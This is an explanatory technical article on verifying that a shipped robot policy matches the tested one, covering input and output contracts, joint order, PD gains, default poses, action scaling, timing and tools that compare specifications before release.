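# Checking that the robot policy being shipped is the one that was tested

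## The parts of a robot policy and where the shipped version can differ from the tested one

A robot policy is the program that turns a robot's sensor readings into commands for its motors. In most current research it consists of a neural network with ordinary code around it. Engineers train the network, usually in a physics simulator, and save its weights in a file called a checkpoint. They test how well the robot walks or grasps with the policy, and if the results are good they install it on robots. By then someone has often rewritten the surrounding code in another language, converted the network to another file format, or typed the settings into a new configuration file. These changes can make the robot move differently even if the weights stay the same.

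The evaluated version is the policy with all the code and settings that produced its test results, and the deployed version is the policy with all those the robot will use after release. Some engineers now check that the two match before shipping. This practice has no settled name, though "deployment contract", "I/O descriptor", "manifest" and "parity check" all refer to parts of it. Most of the writing on it is recent and has not passed peer review.

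### One control step

The Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 driven joints, is a useful example because *What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?* (Amadio and Mingo Hoffman, 2026) describes every stage of its control. The policy runs fifty times a second. At each step, the code reads the sensors and assembles an observation, which is a list of numbers in a fixed order. The observation contains the torso's turning speed, the direction of gravity relative to the torso, each joint's angle minus its angle in a default pose, the joint velocities, the previous action, a description of the movement to imitate, and ten steps of history. The network receives these numbers without joint names or units, so each position in the list must hold the same quantity, in the same units, on the robot as it did in training.

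The network returns one number per joint, the action. These numbers are not yet angles. In a common arrangement, which Amadio and Mingo Hoffman test alongside one that adds the action to the reference movement, the surrounding code computes a target angle for each joint:

target = default pose + scale × action

The scale sets how many radians one unit of action represents. An action of zero commands the default pose. In *Fiatlux* (2026), a simulated benchmark in which a humanoid climbs a ladder to change a light bulb, the default pose is standing.

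The target goes to a PD (proportional-derivative) controller, a small routine that pulls each joint toward its target like a spring with a damper:

torque = Kp × (target − position) − Kd × velocity

Kp is the stiffness and Kd the damping; together they are the PD gains. The PD loop runs faster than the policy. In *Bicycle Acrobatics with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the policy issues targets at 50 Hz, while the PD controller runs at 200 Hz in simulation and at 8,000 Hz on the robot. For a Franka robot arm, *Tune to Learn* (2026) describes a 1,000 Hz loop that also clamps the torques to the arm's limits. The network does not control force directly. The survey *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) finds this division between policy and controller in nearly all work on learned robot policies, and concludes that a target is correct only under the gains used in training.

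A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. It usually has one more stage, an unnormalizer, which converts the network's normalized actions into physical units. The unnormalizer uses normalization statistics, which are per-dimension numbers such as quantiles of the training data. It plays roughly the same role for the motion of an arm and gripper as the scale and default pose do for a humanoid's joints.

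Suppose the robot's configuration file sets the default angle of one knee 0.1 radian too large, a little under six degrees, and Kp is 100 newton-metres per radian. For the same joint position and action, the target moves by 0.1 radian and the torque changes by 100 × 0.1 = 10 newton-metres, even though the network is unchanged. The stiffness is realistic, since Amadio and Mingo Hoffman use 99.1 for the G1's knee. In their simulated tests, the average torque across the lower-body joints was about 6.5 newton-metres, less than this error, although peaks averaged about 51.

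The effect after the first instant is harder to predict. The policy works by feedback, so it could cancel the error by lowering the knee action by about 0.28 (at the same study's knee scale of 0.351). But the default pose also enters the observation. If the robot code uses the wrong angle there too, then once the knee has settled 0.1 radian out of place, the network receives exactly the same reading as it would from a correctly placed knee. Only other signals, such as the tilt of the torso, still reflect the error.

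Engineers often vary such settings at random during training, which can make the network tolerate some error, but the range is small. In *HoloMotion-1 Technical Report*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) shift the default joint positions by at most 0.01 radian, a tenth of the error in the example.

Wrong gains can do as much damage as wrong angles. *From Festival Video to the Stage* (Shehata, 2026) describes a G1 that was trained to perform a Japanese festival dance and also ran a walking policy. The walking policy uses leg stiffnesses of up to 300, while the dance policy uses none above about 99. At a stiffness of 300, a position error of 0.1 radian produces 30 newton-metres of torque, so targets that suit the dance at its own gains would throw the legs about at the walking gains.

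The checkpoint is therefore a poor description of what the engineers tested. Tai (2026) observes in *Same Weights, Different Robot* that reviewers often treat a VLA deployment as the tested policy once the weights, prompt and benchmark match. Tai argues that the policy also includes the image processing, the unnormalizer and the controller's conventions, and that two deployments are equivalent only if they send the same physical actions in every situation. On this view, any setting that changes the robot's actions is part of the policy, wherever the engineers store it. Even if a wrong setting is called a configuration bug instead, somebody has to check the settings along with the weights.

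### Why there are two versions

Training and operation place different demands on software. Amadio and Mingo Hoffman train on 8,192 simulated robots in parallel, while the robot needs only one copy of the policy, which must finish every computation on time. Engineers often write that copy in C++, while the training code is in Python. They export the trained network by converting it into a file for the robot's runtime, often in the ONNX format.

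The simplest kind of export copies only the network and leaves the rest to the user. Isaac Lab's *Exporting Policies with LEAPP*, a guide to an export tool for NVIDIA's robot-learning framework, lists what users must reimplement by hand without the tool, which includes preprocessing observations, postprocessing actions, and handling any memory the network carries from one step to the next. Conversion can also introduce faults, such as badly translated operations, changed number types and small numerical discrepancies. Engineers also change the computation to fit the robot's time budget. HoloMotion-1, a large humanoid policy described by Chen and colleagues, stores intermediate results between steps instead of recomputing them, and they report up to an elevenfold gain in efficiency. The robot code must then also initialize and reset these stored results correctly.

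The settings are stored in a separate file. NVIDIA's *Deploying Policies in Isaac Sim* shows a configuration file that lists stiffness, damping and effort limits for each joint, along with the scaling and clipping of observations. The order of the joints can also differ, even between two products from the same company. According to NVIDIA's *Transferring Policies from Isaac Gym Preview Releases*, an older guide, policies from the earlier simulator take the joints in depth-first order (down one leg to the foot, then the next leg), whereas the later simulator lists them breadth-first (all the hips, then all the knees). Anyone who moves a policy from the earlier simulator to the later one has to reorder both the observations and the actions. Forgetting to do so doesn't cause a crash, because both lists have the same length.

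An interface fault can produce mild symptoms. In *Custom Quadruped Policy Works in IsaacLab but Fails in IsaacSim*, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user describes a four-legged robot that performed well in the training framework but only wiggled in the second simulator. The saved file contained only weights, so the user had rebuilt the network by hand. The user had also checked the time step and gains and tried several action scales. The post does not establish a cause, and an interface fault is only one possibility.

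Zhao, Cathomen and colleagues (2026) describe *AGILE*, an open-source workflow for training humanoids and putting the results on hardware. They write that without a standard contract for inputs and outputs, researchers must manually resolve mismatches in joint order, reconstruct the buffers of past observations and align the action scaling, and that this work introduces "silent bugs". It also hinders running the same tests in a second simulator, so researchers may risk the hardware without having measured the exported policy anywhere else.

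Zhao and colleagues do not count such interface bugs. The main failures they report from their own development came from inaccurate models of the motors and of contact, and from policies that commanded motions too aggressive for real actuators. This is weak evidence that interface bugs are rare, because their workflow generates the input and output description automatically. But it does suggest that much work remains even after those bugs are removed.

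Shehata's dance robot trembled, veered and fell when it ran freshly exported policies that had done very well in simulation. The file loaded without an error and contained the correct network. Shehata traced the fault to the metadata, the settings stored with the network, which on this robot include the gains and the default pose. The training software had written wrong values there, apparently because the random variations used in training had leaked into the export. This is one engineer's unreviewed account, and it describes the mechanism only in outline. Still, the wrong values came from software and not from a typing mistake, so automating the transfer of settings does not guarantee that they are correct.

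### Interface mismatch, reality gap and weak policy

An interface mismatch is a difference between the evaluated and deployed versions in how the code builds inputs, interprets outputs or times its steps. A robot can also fail after release because the real world differs from the simulator. *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey by Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), calls this difference the reality gap, and the resulting difference in a given policy's results the performance gap. For example, a real robot's links bend, friction varies, and a drop in battery voltage lowers the torque that the motors can deliver. Comparing two configuration files will not reveal these physical differences, or a weak policy that would do the task badly even if the software matched perfectly.

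Some surveys count interface differences as part of the gap. Aljalbout and colleagues list mismatched control rates and missing filters among its contributors, and *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) includes action interfaces and controller frequencies. The second survey also notes that accurate modelling and consistent control interfaces can often reduce such differences, while latency, friction and deformation are harder to eliminate. That is a good reason to treat the interface separately. Engineers can often find a wrong joint order by reading two files and can correct it completely, whereas they have to measure friction on a machine and then approximate it.

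PD gains are set in software, but how a motor responds to them depends on physics. *ZEST* (2026), a method for teaching robots athletic skills, uses the same gains in simulation and on hardware to limit the mismatch, but the motors may still respond differently. Isaac Lab's *Training a Gear Insertion Policy and ROS Deployment*, a tutorial on moving a gear-fitting policy to a real arm, lists gains under "system response", separately from the consistency of inputs and of outputs. To tell these cases apart, it advises engineers to give the real robot the same initial observations as the simulated one and compare how the two respond. If the observations match and the motion differs, the fault lies in the physics or the controller. Zhao and colleagues recommend an even simpler test for the training environment, which is to command an action of zero and see whether the robot stands stably. This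 tends to reveal a wrong default pose or action offset immediately.

Some differences are deliberate. The gear tutorial reports an action scale of 0.0325 instead of 0.025, so that commands are large enough to overcome static friction in the real arm's joints. The bicycle robot's controller runs forty times as fast on hardware as in simulation. A check that required every value to match would reject both, so somebody has to state which differences are intended and how large they may be.

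When a robot misbehaves for unknown reasons, it makes sense to check the interface first. Comparing settings can take minutes, while each training run in Amadio and Mingo Hoffman's study took about 25 hours. UniLab's *Sim-to-Real Overview*, the documentation of another training framework, also tells users to debug the contract before they change the reward or tune the hardware.

### The contract and the check in outline

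In software, a contract is a precise statement of what one piece of code must supply to another and what it must get back. For a square-root function on real numbers, the caller must supply a non-negative number, and the function must return a number whose square is the input. Two teams can then write the two sides separately and test each against the contract. Compilers automatically enforce part of a contract, such as the number and type of the arguments, but that is not enough for robots. A compiler can accept twenty-nine joint angles in the wrong order because there are still twenty-nine numbers, and it can accept degrees in place of radians because both can have the same data type. The contract therefore also has to record what the values mean, including their names, order, units and timing.

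UniLab defines a deployable policy as the exported policy together with the exact observation and action contracts of its task. The policy and its contracts must still match after every update. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns about updates that replace the weights but keep the previous action convention, because the robot may then carry out a correction it has learned as a movement nobody intended.

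Engineers first extract a specification from the evaluated version. This is a machine-readable record of how that version builds its inputs, interprets its outputs and keeps time. They then extract a second specification from the deployed version, using the files and code that will run on the robot, because copying the first specification would mean comparing it with itself. A program compares the two specifications on every entry in the contract, using a rule for each entry. For example, joint order might have to match exactly, while a measured delay might only have to match within a small tolerance. If all entries agree, the release goes ahead. Otherwise, the release gate, a check that must pass before anyone may install the version on robots, blocks the release until an engineer corrects the value or records the difference as intended. In the knee example, engineers would learn before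 switching on the robot that the two versions' default angles for one joint differ by 0.1 radian.

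## What the contract records and how each entry is compared

The knee example was easy because both specifications listed the knee's default angle under the same name and in the same unit. A contract has to ensure the same for every setting that can change the robot's motion, but engineers have not agreed on a standard list of these settings. The published lists overlap only partly, mostly because their writers work with different kinds of robot.

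Tai proposes a minimum manifest of nine entries for VLA models that control an arm. It records a hash of the checkpoint (a short string computed from the file's contents, which changes if they do), the key that selects the normalization statistics, a hash of those statistics, a mask marking which action dimensions the unnormalizer rescales, the number of action dimensions, the gripper convention, whether actions are absolute or relative, the control frequency, and how long the robot holds each action. For policies that predict several actions at a time or encode actions as tokens, Tai adds the rule for executing a predicted sequence of actions, the image preprocessing, the camera orientation, the body-state fields in the observation, and the rule for turning tokens into actions.

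Legged robots need other entries. *Hardware Safety Layers*, a UniLab guide, lists the settings that UniLab's tool exports for the G1: the action scale, a smoothing factor, the default angles, the joint limits and the PD gains. A companion guide, *G1 Whole-Body Motion Tracking on Hardware*, adds the order, width and history length of each observation segment. Another training framework, genelab, writes a metadata file beside each exported policy. According to genelab's *How to Harden a Policy for Sim2Real*, the file lists the observation terms in order, with each term's name, width, scale and clipping range. It also contains the width and range of the action and the names of the task and checkpoint.

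How the program should compare two values depends on where they come from. People choose the gripper convention and the action scale, so these should be exactly the same in both versions. If a setting has one value per joint or per camera, the program should pair the values by name before comparing them. Delays and camera positions are measured, and measurements vary, so these values need a tolerance. No file reliably records whether the real left elbow bends the same way as the simulated one, so an engineer has to move the joint to find out.

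Even chosen values need a small tolerance if they are decimals. Two programs may store 0.351 in different number formats and get back values that differ around the eighth decimal place. A relative tolerance of one part in a million allows for this rounding and still catches a mistyped digit.

### Inputs

A width check compares how many numbers the network takes with how many the robot's code supplies. UniLab's simulation prototype does not run if the two differ. *Policies*, a project page for a small walking robot on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, describes a mismatch that this check catches. The robot's software builds an observation of 61 numbers, 13 of which are the operator's command. An older family of policies takes a 3-number command and therefore 51 numbers in total. The software rejects those files when it loads them, with a message that gives both widths. According to the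 page, this makes it possible to diagnose a problem that would otherwise have made the robot move in ways nobody could explain.

But all nine policies on that page take 61 numbers and return 14. One kicks with the left leg and another with the right. If someone installs one in place of the other, the widths still match, but the robot kicks with the wrong leg. Comparing checkpoint hashes would reveal the mistake immediately.

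A width check also fails to catch segments in the wrong order. In UniLab's layout for the G1, five segments contain 29 numbers each: the reference positions, the reference velocities, the measured positions relative to the default pose, the measured velocities and the previous actions. With one step of history, the whole observation has 154 numbers, and those five segments can be arranged in 120 ways without changing the total. If the robot's code swaps measured positions and velocities while the robot stands still with bent knees, the network receives zeros as positions, as if every joint were at its default angle, and the bend of the knees as a velocity. It then outputs actions to counter a movement that isn't happening. The ordered list of segment names must therefore match exactly, as must the ordered list of joint names inside each segment. genelab tells users to make this comparison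 before shipping and calls a wrongly ordered or scaled observation the most common silent failure in deployment, though it gives no data for that ranking.

Each segment also needs a unit and a frame of reference. An angle of 0.5 radians is 28.6 degrees, so a robot that supplies degrees to a network trained on radians gives it a number 57 times too large. If the code then clips the value to an allowed range, the error becomes smaller and harder to notice. A wrong frame can be worse because the numbers look normal. If the motion sensor's axes are rotated a quarter turn about the vertical from the torso's, a forward lean reaches the network as a sideways one, and the robot may step sideways while it falls forward.

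Software often represents orientation as a quaternion, four numbers that describe a rotation. *XPolicyLab* (Chen, Chen, Nian and colleagues, 2026), a common standard for connecting policies to simulators and robots, fixes their order as w, x, y, z, but other software puts w last. With w first, (1, 0, 0, 0) means no rotation. Code that expects w last reads the same numbers as a half turn about the x axis, so a level gripper appears upside down. The contract should require conventions to match exactly, but a label can be wrong, so frames also need a physical test. UniLab recommends hanging the robot from a gantry and running the policy with the motors' torque switched off, and says that mistakes in axis order and joint order are easiest to catch then. An engineer can tilt the torso or bend one joint by hand and watch which number changes.

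The contract must record where observations are scaled as well as the scale itself, and both entries must match exactly. genelab's exporter builds the scaling and clipping of observations into the exported network, so the robot must supply raw readings. Robot code from a project without this feature may scale the readings as well. If the scale for joint velocities is 0.05, scaling twice gives the network a twentieth of the correct value. The network then reacts as though the joints were almost still, so the robot probably brakes too little and overshoots. Comparing the scales alone could miss this error, because both specifications could correctly list 0.05.

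Simulators add artificial noise and sensor offsets during training, and genelab tells users not to reproduce them on hardware, where the sensors have their own errors. The contract can record the absence of this added noise and these offsets on hardware as an intended difference.

The history of past readings has a length and an order. A wrong length usually changes the input width, but a wrong order does not. In the G1 layout, each further step of history adds 61 numbers. If the tested code lists the oldest reading first and the robot's code lists the newest first, the network receives the readings from a bending knee as if the knee were straightening.

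Cameras need to be matched by name. PickNik, a company that makes robot-control software, documents an interface that sends images in one list and camera names in another, in the same order. According to PickNik's *Connect a VLA Policy to the ExecutePolicy Behavior*, the user's connecting code must handle resizing, normalization and colour conversion. If that code doesn't use the names, it can feed the wrist view into the network's input for the view of the whole table. If it doesn't account for the colour encoding, it can swap red and blue, and a robot told to take the red block may reach for the blue one. *XPolicyLab* prevents this colour error by decoding all images in shared code, so that every policy receives the same colour order and layout.

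The contract should record the remaining image preprocessing steps in order. *SSR* (2026), a method for humanoids that walk over rough terrain, filters depth images of 640 × 360 pixels, downsamples them, fills holes and crops them to 36 × 36. If the robot's code cropped first and downsampled afterwards, it could produce an image of the right size that covers a much smaller patch of ground. The contract should also label width and height, because image sizes can be ambiguous without labels. *Prism-GRPO* (2026), a training method for VLA models, reports resizing a 640 × 480 camera image to 240 × 320. Presumably the first size lists width first and the second lists height first, since the resizing would otherwise turn a landscape image into a portrait one.

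The position of the camera is a measured quantity. SSR's robot has its camera pitched 50 degrees downward, and no other robot will have exactly that angle. *Physical AI* accounts for this in its example release manifest for a fleet of vial-handling robots. The manifest ties each robot to its own camera, tool and force-sensor calibration, and sets a procedure and tolerances for that calibration. It also lists the motor firmware and the supported hardware revisions, which are missing from all three lists above.

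### Outputs

A four-legged robot with three joints per leg provides a small example of wrong joint order. The evaluated version lists the joints leg by leg, as in NVIDIA's earlier simulator, and the deployed version groups them by type, as in its later simulator. FL means front left, RR means rear right, and so on.

| Position | Evaluated version | Deployed version | p | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
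| 0 | FL hip | FL hip | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | FL thigh | FR hip | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | FL calf | RL hip | 8 | 6 |
| 3 | FR hip | RR hip | 1 | 9 |
| 4 | FR thigh | FL thigh | 5 | 1 |
| 5 | FR calf | FR thigh | 9 | 4 |
| 6 | RL hip | RL thigh | 2 | 7 |
| 7 | RL thigh | RR thigh | 6 | 10 |
| 8 | RL calf | FL calf | 10 | 2 |
| 9 | RR hip | FR calf | 3 | 5 |
| 10 | RR thigh | RL calf | 7 | 8 |
| 11 | RR calf | RR calf | 11 | 11 |

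The shape check passes, because both lists have twelve entries. A comparison of names, position by position, fails at ten of the twelve. Both lists contain the same names, though, so a program can repair the order. To build the network's input it uses the column p:

network input[i] = robot reading[p[i]]

The network expects the front left thigh at position 1, and the robot supplies that joint at position 4, so p[1] is 4. The actions travel in the other direction and need the inverse, q:

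robot command[j] = network output[q[j]]

The robot's position 1 is the front right hip, which the network lists at position 3, so q[1] is 3. Applying p to the actions as well as the inputs sends the right command only to the first and last joints. Applying p and then q to a test list should return it unchanged, which catches that mistake. The test also passes if p and q are swapped, so it is safer to have a program compute both from the joint names.

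Without the repair, the robot's rear left hip receives the command for the front left calf. On a robot like this, the calf might have a default angle of −1.5 radians, so the hip would try to swing the leg 86 degrees sideways, which would be obvious. The fault is harder to notice if the robot's code adds its own default angles, in the correct order, after it receives the network's output. An action of zero then makes the robot stand normally, so it passes the zero-action test that Zhao and colleagues recommend, and the fault appears only once the policy starts to move the legs.

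Gains, limits, scales and default angles also come as lists with one value per joint and need the same treatment. UniLab shows its default angles, limits and gains as plain lists and tells users to verify the joint order before they run the robot. PickNik's software matches each position in the policy's response to a joint by name, whatever the order, and requires the response to include every commanded joint and no others.

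After the joint order, the contract records the action scale and default angle used to convert each action into a target. SSR uses an action scale of 0.25 for the leg joints and 0.2 for turning the waist. A robot program that used 0.25 for all joints would turn the waist a quarter further than it should. A wrong default angle has the effect described for the knee. Both entries should be matched by joint name, and their values should be equal up to rounding.

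Absolute and relative actions are easy to confuse because both can be joint angles. Suppose an elbow is at 1.2 radians and should move to 1.21. A policy with absolute actions outputs 1.21, and one with relative actions outputs 0.01. If the robot's code treats 0.01 as an absolute target, it drives the elbow almost to zero. If it treats 1.21 as a change, it commands the elbow to 2.41. The entry should require an exact match, and for relative actions it should also record the reference point, which might be the measured position, the previous target, or the position when the policy made its prediction.

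For policies with an unnormalizer, Tai's manifest records both the key and the hash of the statistics. The key alone is not enough, since someone can recompute the statistics and save them under the old name. A wrong mask causes a subtler fault by making the unnormalizer rescale gripper commands, which are often already in the units the controller expects. Tai reports the share of actions that a change in the statistics moves by more than 0.20, but warns that 0.20 is only a reporting scale, not a safety margin. Until someone has measured how much error a particular task can tolerate, requiring identical hashes is more cautious than allowing small differences in the statistics.

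The gripper needs its own entry, because a reversed sign makes the hand open where it should close, or drop an object in the middle of a lift. The entry should also record the range, since some software uses 0 to 1 and some uses −1 to 1. Later safeguards may not catch these errors. PickNik's software checks arm movements against joint limits and for collisions, but with the common type of gripper controller it only clamps the target to the gripper's mechanical range, and the documentation warns that a policy can open the gripper while it is holding something. The contract should require matching sign and range conventions and one open-and-close test on the robot.

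### Control

SSR uses a humanoid that weighs about 39 kg, with a Kp of 120 for the knee and hip pitch, 40 for ankle pitch and 20 for ankle roll. If the ankle roll joint were given the hip pitch gains, it would pull six times as hard, and the foot would probably shake or slap the ground. The check should match gains by joint name and then require them to be equal. Equal lists of gains don't prove that the joint order is right, though. SSR uses the same gains for hip yaw and hip roll, so swapping those two joints leaves the list unchanged. The policy also controls only 21 of the robot's 29 joints, and a complete contract would state what holds the other eight in place.

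The contract must record both the value of each limit and what the code does when a target exceeds it, because robots with the same limit can behave differently. UniLab moves an excessive target back to the limit and continues. PickNik's software rejects the whole sequence of actions before it reaches the controller, so the robot stops.

UniLab's prototype then smooths the targets. The usual formula for this kind of smoothing is

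command = α × new target + (1 − α) × previous command

In UniLab's example, α is 1, which means no smoothing. If an engineer set it to 0.2 to make the motion gentler, the command would take about ten steps to cover 90% of a sudden change in target. At fifty steps a second, that is a fifth of a second, long enough for a robot to lose its balance before the leg reaches its new position. Small changes in α produce proportionate delays, but no source gives a tolerance for it. Since α is a chosen value, there is little reason to allow any.

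A rate limiter caps how far a joint may move in one step. Prism-GRPO adds one on the physical arm to prevent abrupt motions. If the policy commands a movement of more than 0.05 radian in one step for any of the six arm joints, the limiter scales down all six movements by the same factor. For example, movements of 0.10 and 0.04 radian become 0.05 and 0.02. The arm keeps its direction but takes longer. The limiter doesn't apply to the gripper, so during a fast approach the gripper could close before the arm reaches the object. The contract should record the limiter as an intended difference, and engineers should repeat the evaluation with it switched on.

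Safety functions are hard to compare from written records, because what matters is whether they work. UniLab describes three tests to run before connecting the policy. They check that the software rejects an invalid number, that it clamps a target outside the joint's range, and that the controller enters its safe state when actions stop arriving.

### Timing

A policy with relative actions is especially sensitive to the control rate. If each action moves the hand 1 cm and the tested version executed ten actions a second, the hand moved at 10 cm a second. If the shipped version executes twenty a second, the same actions move the hand twice as fast. Tai therefore lists both the control frequency and the time for which the robot holds each action. The entry also has to specify which frequency it records, because a robot can have several. SSR's robot receives depth images at 60 Hz, runs the policy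 at 50 Hz and exchanges messages with the motor controller at 1,000 Hz.

The action rate is a chosen value, so it should match exactly. A policy can report the time step it was trained with, and if PickNik's software is set to a different one, it warns the operator but still plays the actions at its own setting. If the policy was trained at 30 steps a second and the software is set to 50, the robot moves two thirds faster than it should. The same software will not start if its general speed control is set below 100%, on the grounds that a policy runs at the speed it was trained at. It is hard to see why a mismatched time step should get only a warning, and a release check should block both.

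UniLab's motion-tracking policy has another clock that determines how far the reference movement has advanced. The guide requires that this clock never run backwards, run faster than in training, or jump after an interruption in communication. A jump would require the robot to move from one dance pose to a much later one in a single step.

The contract's delay value comes from measurement and needs an upper bound. While a large policy computes its next actions, the robot continues with the old ones. If the computation takes 120 milliseconds and the robot executes 30 actions a second, about four actions in the new sequence are for moments that have already passed. PickNik's software measures this delay and passes it to the policy as a number of steps. If a sequence arrives so late that the robot has to pause, the images used to compute it may be seconds old, and the robot can reach for an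 object that someone has since moved.

Policies that predict a sequence of actions, called a chunk, also need an entry for how many of those actions the robot executes before it requests the next chunk. Prism-GRPO predicts 25 at a time. A robot that executes all 25 doesn't react to a slipping can until the end of the chunk, whereas one that executes five reacts much sooner but may jerk at each change of plan. In *XPolicyLab*, the program on the simulator's or robot's side sets this number because it has the control rate, so a specification extracted from the policy alone will not contain it.

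### Two implemented comparisons

*Nautilus* (Jin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a plugin that lets an AI coding agent connect robot policies to simulated benchmarks and real robots. When a user asks to run a policy on a benchmark, the plugin looks up a specification for each in a registry, or has the agent generate the missing one. It compares the two specifications before starting any resource-intensive software. The comparison covers the observation field names, number types, action shape, control mode and gripper convention, and has three possible outcomes.

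"Native" means that the specifications match and the pair can run directly. "Compatible zero-shot" means that a few standard conversions will make them match without retraining. "Incompatible action" means that the actions differ fundamentally, so the plugin stops with an error that points to retraining. Jin and colleagues justify checking early on the grounds that comparing specifications takes seconds, whereas a mismatch found during the run appears after both environments have started, as a refused connection or a shape error.

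In the middle case, the plugin writes a converter that applies five rules in a fixed order. It renames fields, splits chunks into single actions, drops extra dimensions, fills missing dimensions with zeros, and converts images to the expected format. The paper's example pairs the VLA model π0 with LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. The action widths match, but the main camera image is named "agentview_rgb" in LIBERO and "image" in the policy. The plugin classifies the pair as compatible zero-shot, renames the field, converts the image format, and runs one trial episode. A benchmark program can also recheck the action width when it connects to a policy, before the first step.

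The comparison is between a policy and a benchmark or robot, and it would need some changes to be used for a release. Two of the five rules are risky there. Cutting off surplus dimensions assumes that they come last, and filling in zeros is risky because zero is a meaningful value. It may mean a straight knee for a joint angle, or contact for a distance. More generally, a converter written after the evaluation is deployed with the policy but was never tested with it. A release check should treat "compatible zero-shot" as a mismatch until someone has repeated the tests with the converter in place.

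Jin and colleagues ran released policies through their benchmark connections and compared the success rates with published reference rates. Over 16 pairs of policy and benchmark, the differences ranged from 3.8 percentage points below the reference to 2.2 above. They also removed support for a benchmark from existing policy code and had a coding agent rebuild it. With the stronger of two language models, the agent always produced code that ran to the end, with or without the plugin. Its score was close enough to the reference in 98.7% of cases with the plugin and 95.4% without. When the agent also had to rebuild the benchmark's side of the connection, the figure fell to 87.6%. They did not measure how many errors the comparison of contract entries catches.

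Under the hardest of these conditions, connecting code ran to completion but gave the wrong result in about one case in eight. An interface mismatch would look like this, but the paper does not trace the bad scores to particular faults. The comparison meant to define "close enough" sets no universal threshold. The paper also does not report how often the gate blocked a pair, or how often it was right to do so.

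*XPolicyLab* runs the checks that need the fewest resources first. Static checks look at the configuration, software imports and scripts without starting the policy. Next, a stand-in for the simulator starts the policy server, sends it observations, checks the structure of the returned actions, tries several environments at once and resets the episode. This stage needs neither a simulator nor a robot. The policy connects to a real benchmark only after this stage finishes. The first stage would catch a missing library, and the second would catch an action with a missing field. Both would probably miss a reversed gripper, because the stand-in has no objects to grip.

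The paper's study measured the labour of connecting a policy to a benchmark. Six engineers who were new to the standard each connected the VLA model π0.5 to a simulated benchmark in three ways, in varying order. The median time was over five hours from scratch, about two hours with the standard, and about thirty minutes with the standard and a coding agent. Handwritten code fell from about 300 lines to 120 and then to almost none. Debugging time, the study's closest measure to an error count, fell from an hour and a half to ten minutes. But timing stopped at the first successful run, and a policy with a slightly wrong scale can succeed once. The paper describes the result as an indicative case study.

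*XPolicyLab* makes a second argument for the standard. On the RoboTwin benchmark, the leading policy's success rate falls from 77.8% under normal conditions to 1.9% when the scenes vary at random, while the third-place policy's falls only from 70.7% to 46.0%. The paper argues that such gaps are interpretable only because all policies receive observations under the same contract. This is partly convincing, because the shared code rules out differences in how the benchmark packs its data. But each policy's own adapter still does the resizing and normalization, and a fault there would also lower the score.

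### What a comparison of fields cannot see

Tai points out that the two possible results of a check have different weight. A failed check is strong evidence that the robot would not run the intended policy, while a passed one clears only a single necessary condition. One reason is that a program can compare only the entries it has. The three lists from the beginning of this section leave different gaps:

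| Entry | Tai | UniLab | genelab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity of the weights | hash | not listed | checkpoint name |
| Order of inputs | for some policies | yes | yes |
| Input scale and clipping | not listed | not listed | yes |
| History length | not listed | yes | not listed |
| Action scale or statistics | yes | yes | not listed |
| Default pose | not listed | yes | not listed |
| Absolute or relative action | yes | not listed | not listed |
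| PD gains | not listed | yes | not listed |
| Control frequency | yes | not listed | not listed |

A comparison based on Tai's list or genelab's would miss the wrong knee angle. Genelab's omission is odd, because the same guide tells users to compute each target from the action scale and default pose used in training, and they have to find those values elsewhere. A check based on either exported list would also miss a policy running at twice its proper rate.

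A program can at least refuse to treat a missing entry as a match, which is stricter than common practice. PickNik's example server looks for the joint names the policy was trained with and rejects a request whose joints differ. If it finds no names, it reads the joint values in the order they arrive and logs a warning. That may be a sensible default for a first experiment, but a release check should fail if the names are missing.

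Equal entries can also have different meanings. In the smoothing formula above, α is the weight of the new target, but some code uses it as the weight of the old command. If two files both contain "alpha: 1.0", UniLab's value, a robot using the first convention would walk without smoothing, while one using the second would stay frozen at its initial command. The "previous action" in the observation has a similar problem. In UniLab's layout it is the raw output of the network, but a robot program could reasonably use the same name for the final joint target, after scaling, adding the default pose and clipping. The network would then receive quite different numbers, even though the segment had the correct name and width.

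PickNik documents a case in which two programs count from different starting points. Its software sets the number of steps for which a new chunk should stay close to the old one. It starts counting after the steps that will have passed by the time the new chunk arrives. LeRobot, a widely used library for robot learning, counts from the start of the chunk. If four steps will have passed and PickNik's setting is six, LeRobot's must be ten. Copying the six into LeRobot leaves only two steps after those four in which the new chunk stays close to the old one, so the transition between chunks becomes rougher. Comparing the two settings directly would not catch this error, because they should be different.

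Writing definitions into the contract reduces such errors. An entry can give the formula instead of "alpha", and "network output before scaling" instead of "previous action". But the definition only describes the code, and someone may change the code without updating the definition. Joint direction is the hardest case. Both specifications can list the left elbow, give its angle in radians and have the same limits, even though a positive angle bends the simulated arm and straightens the real one.

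## How the two specifications are extracted

A robot's software usually stores the same setting in several places. The stiffness of a knee, for example, may appear in the simulator's model of the robot, the training configuration, the exported policy file, the robot's own configuration and the motor controller's memory. If these copies disagree, the result of a comparison depends on which copies the program reads.

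### Declared and effective values

A declared value is what a file or manual lists for a setting. The effective value is what the running software uses after applying its defaults and any overrides. Suppose the robot's model file lists a knee stiffness of 80, the policy's configuration replaces this with 99, and an engineer starts the controller with an option that sets it to 120. All three values are declared, but the effective value is 120. A program that extracts both specifications from the policy's configuration would find 99 in each and approve the release despite the override.

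A robot policy can run with settings that differ from its saved configuration. NVIDIA's *Tutorial 13*, which explains how to prepare a legged robot for a walking policy in the Isaac Sim simulator, tells users to set the joints to match the policy's configuration, because the robot's model file may contain other values. LeRobot saves a policy's processing steps in a configuration file, but according to Hugging Face's *Processors*, the function that loads them also accepts overrides. An engineer can therefore change a step without changing the saved file or its hash.

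Empty entries need interpretation. If one file lists the scale of an observation as "null", the software presumably doesn't scale it, which agrees with a robot file that lists 1.0. In another program, an empty entry may mean "use the default", which a software update can change. It is safer to record the number in use in both specifications.

Even a correct file may not be in use yet. Asimov's *RL Policy*, a guide to the firmware of a two-legged robot, tells users to copy a new policy file to the robot and then restart the firmware. If someone forgets to restart it, the old policy presumably still controls the legs, and a check of the new file on disk would pass even though that policy isn't running.

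A success message from the robot doesn't show that a request took effect either. Shehata found that the G1's firmware lets an outside program control the motors only if the robot is in a damped state. If the robot is standing or walking, the request returns success but has no effect. Shehata's program therefore repeats the request every 4 milliseconds until the actuators report the new stiffness. These reported values are about as close as software can get to the effective gains.

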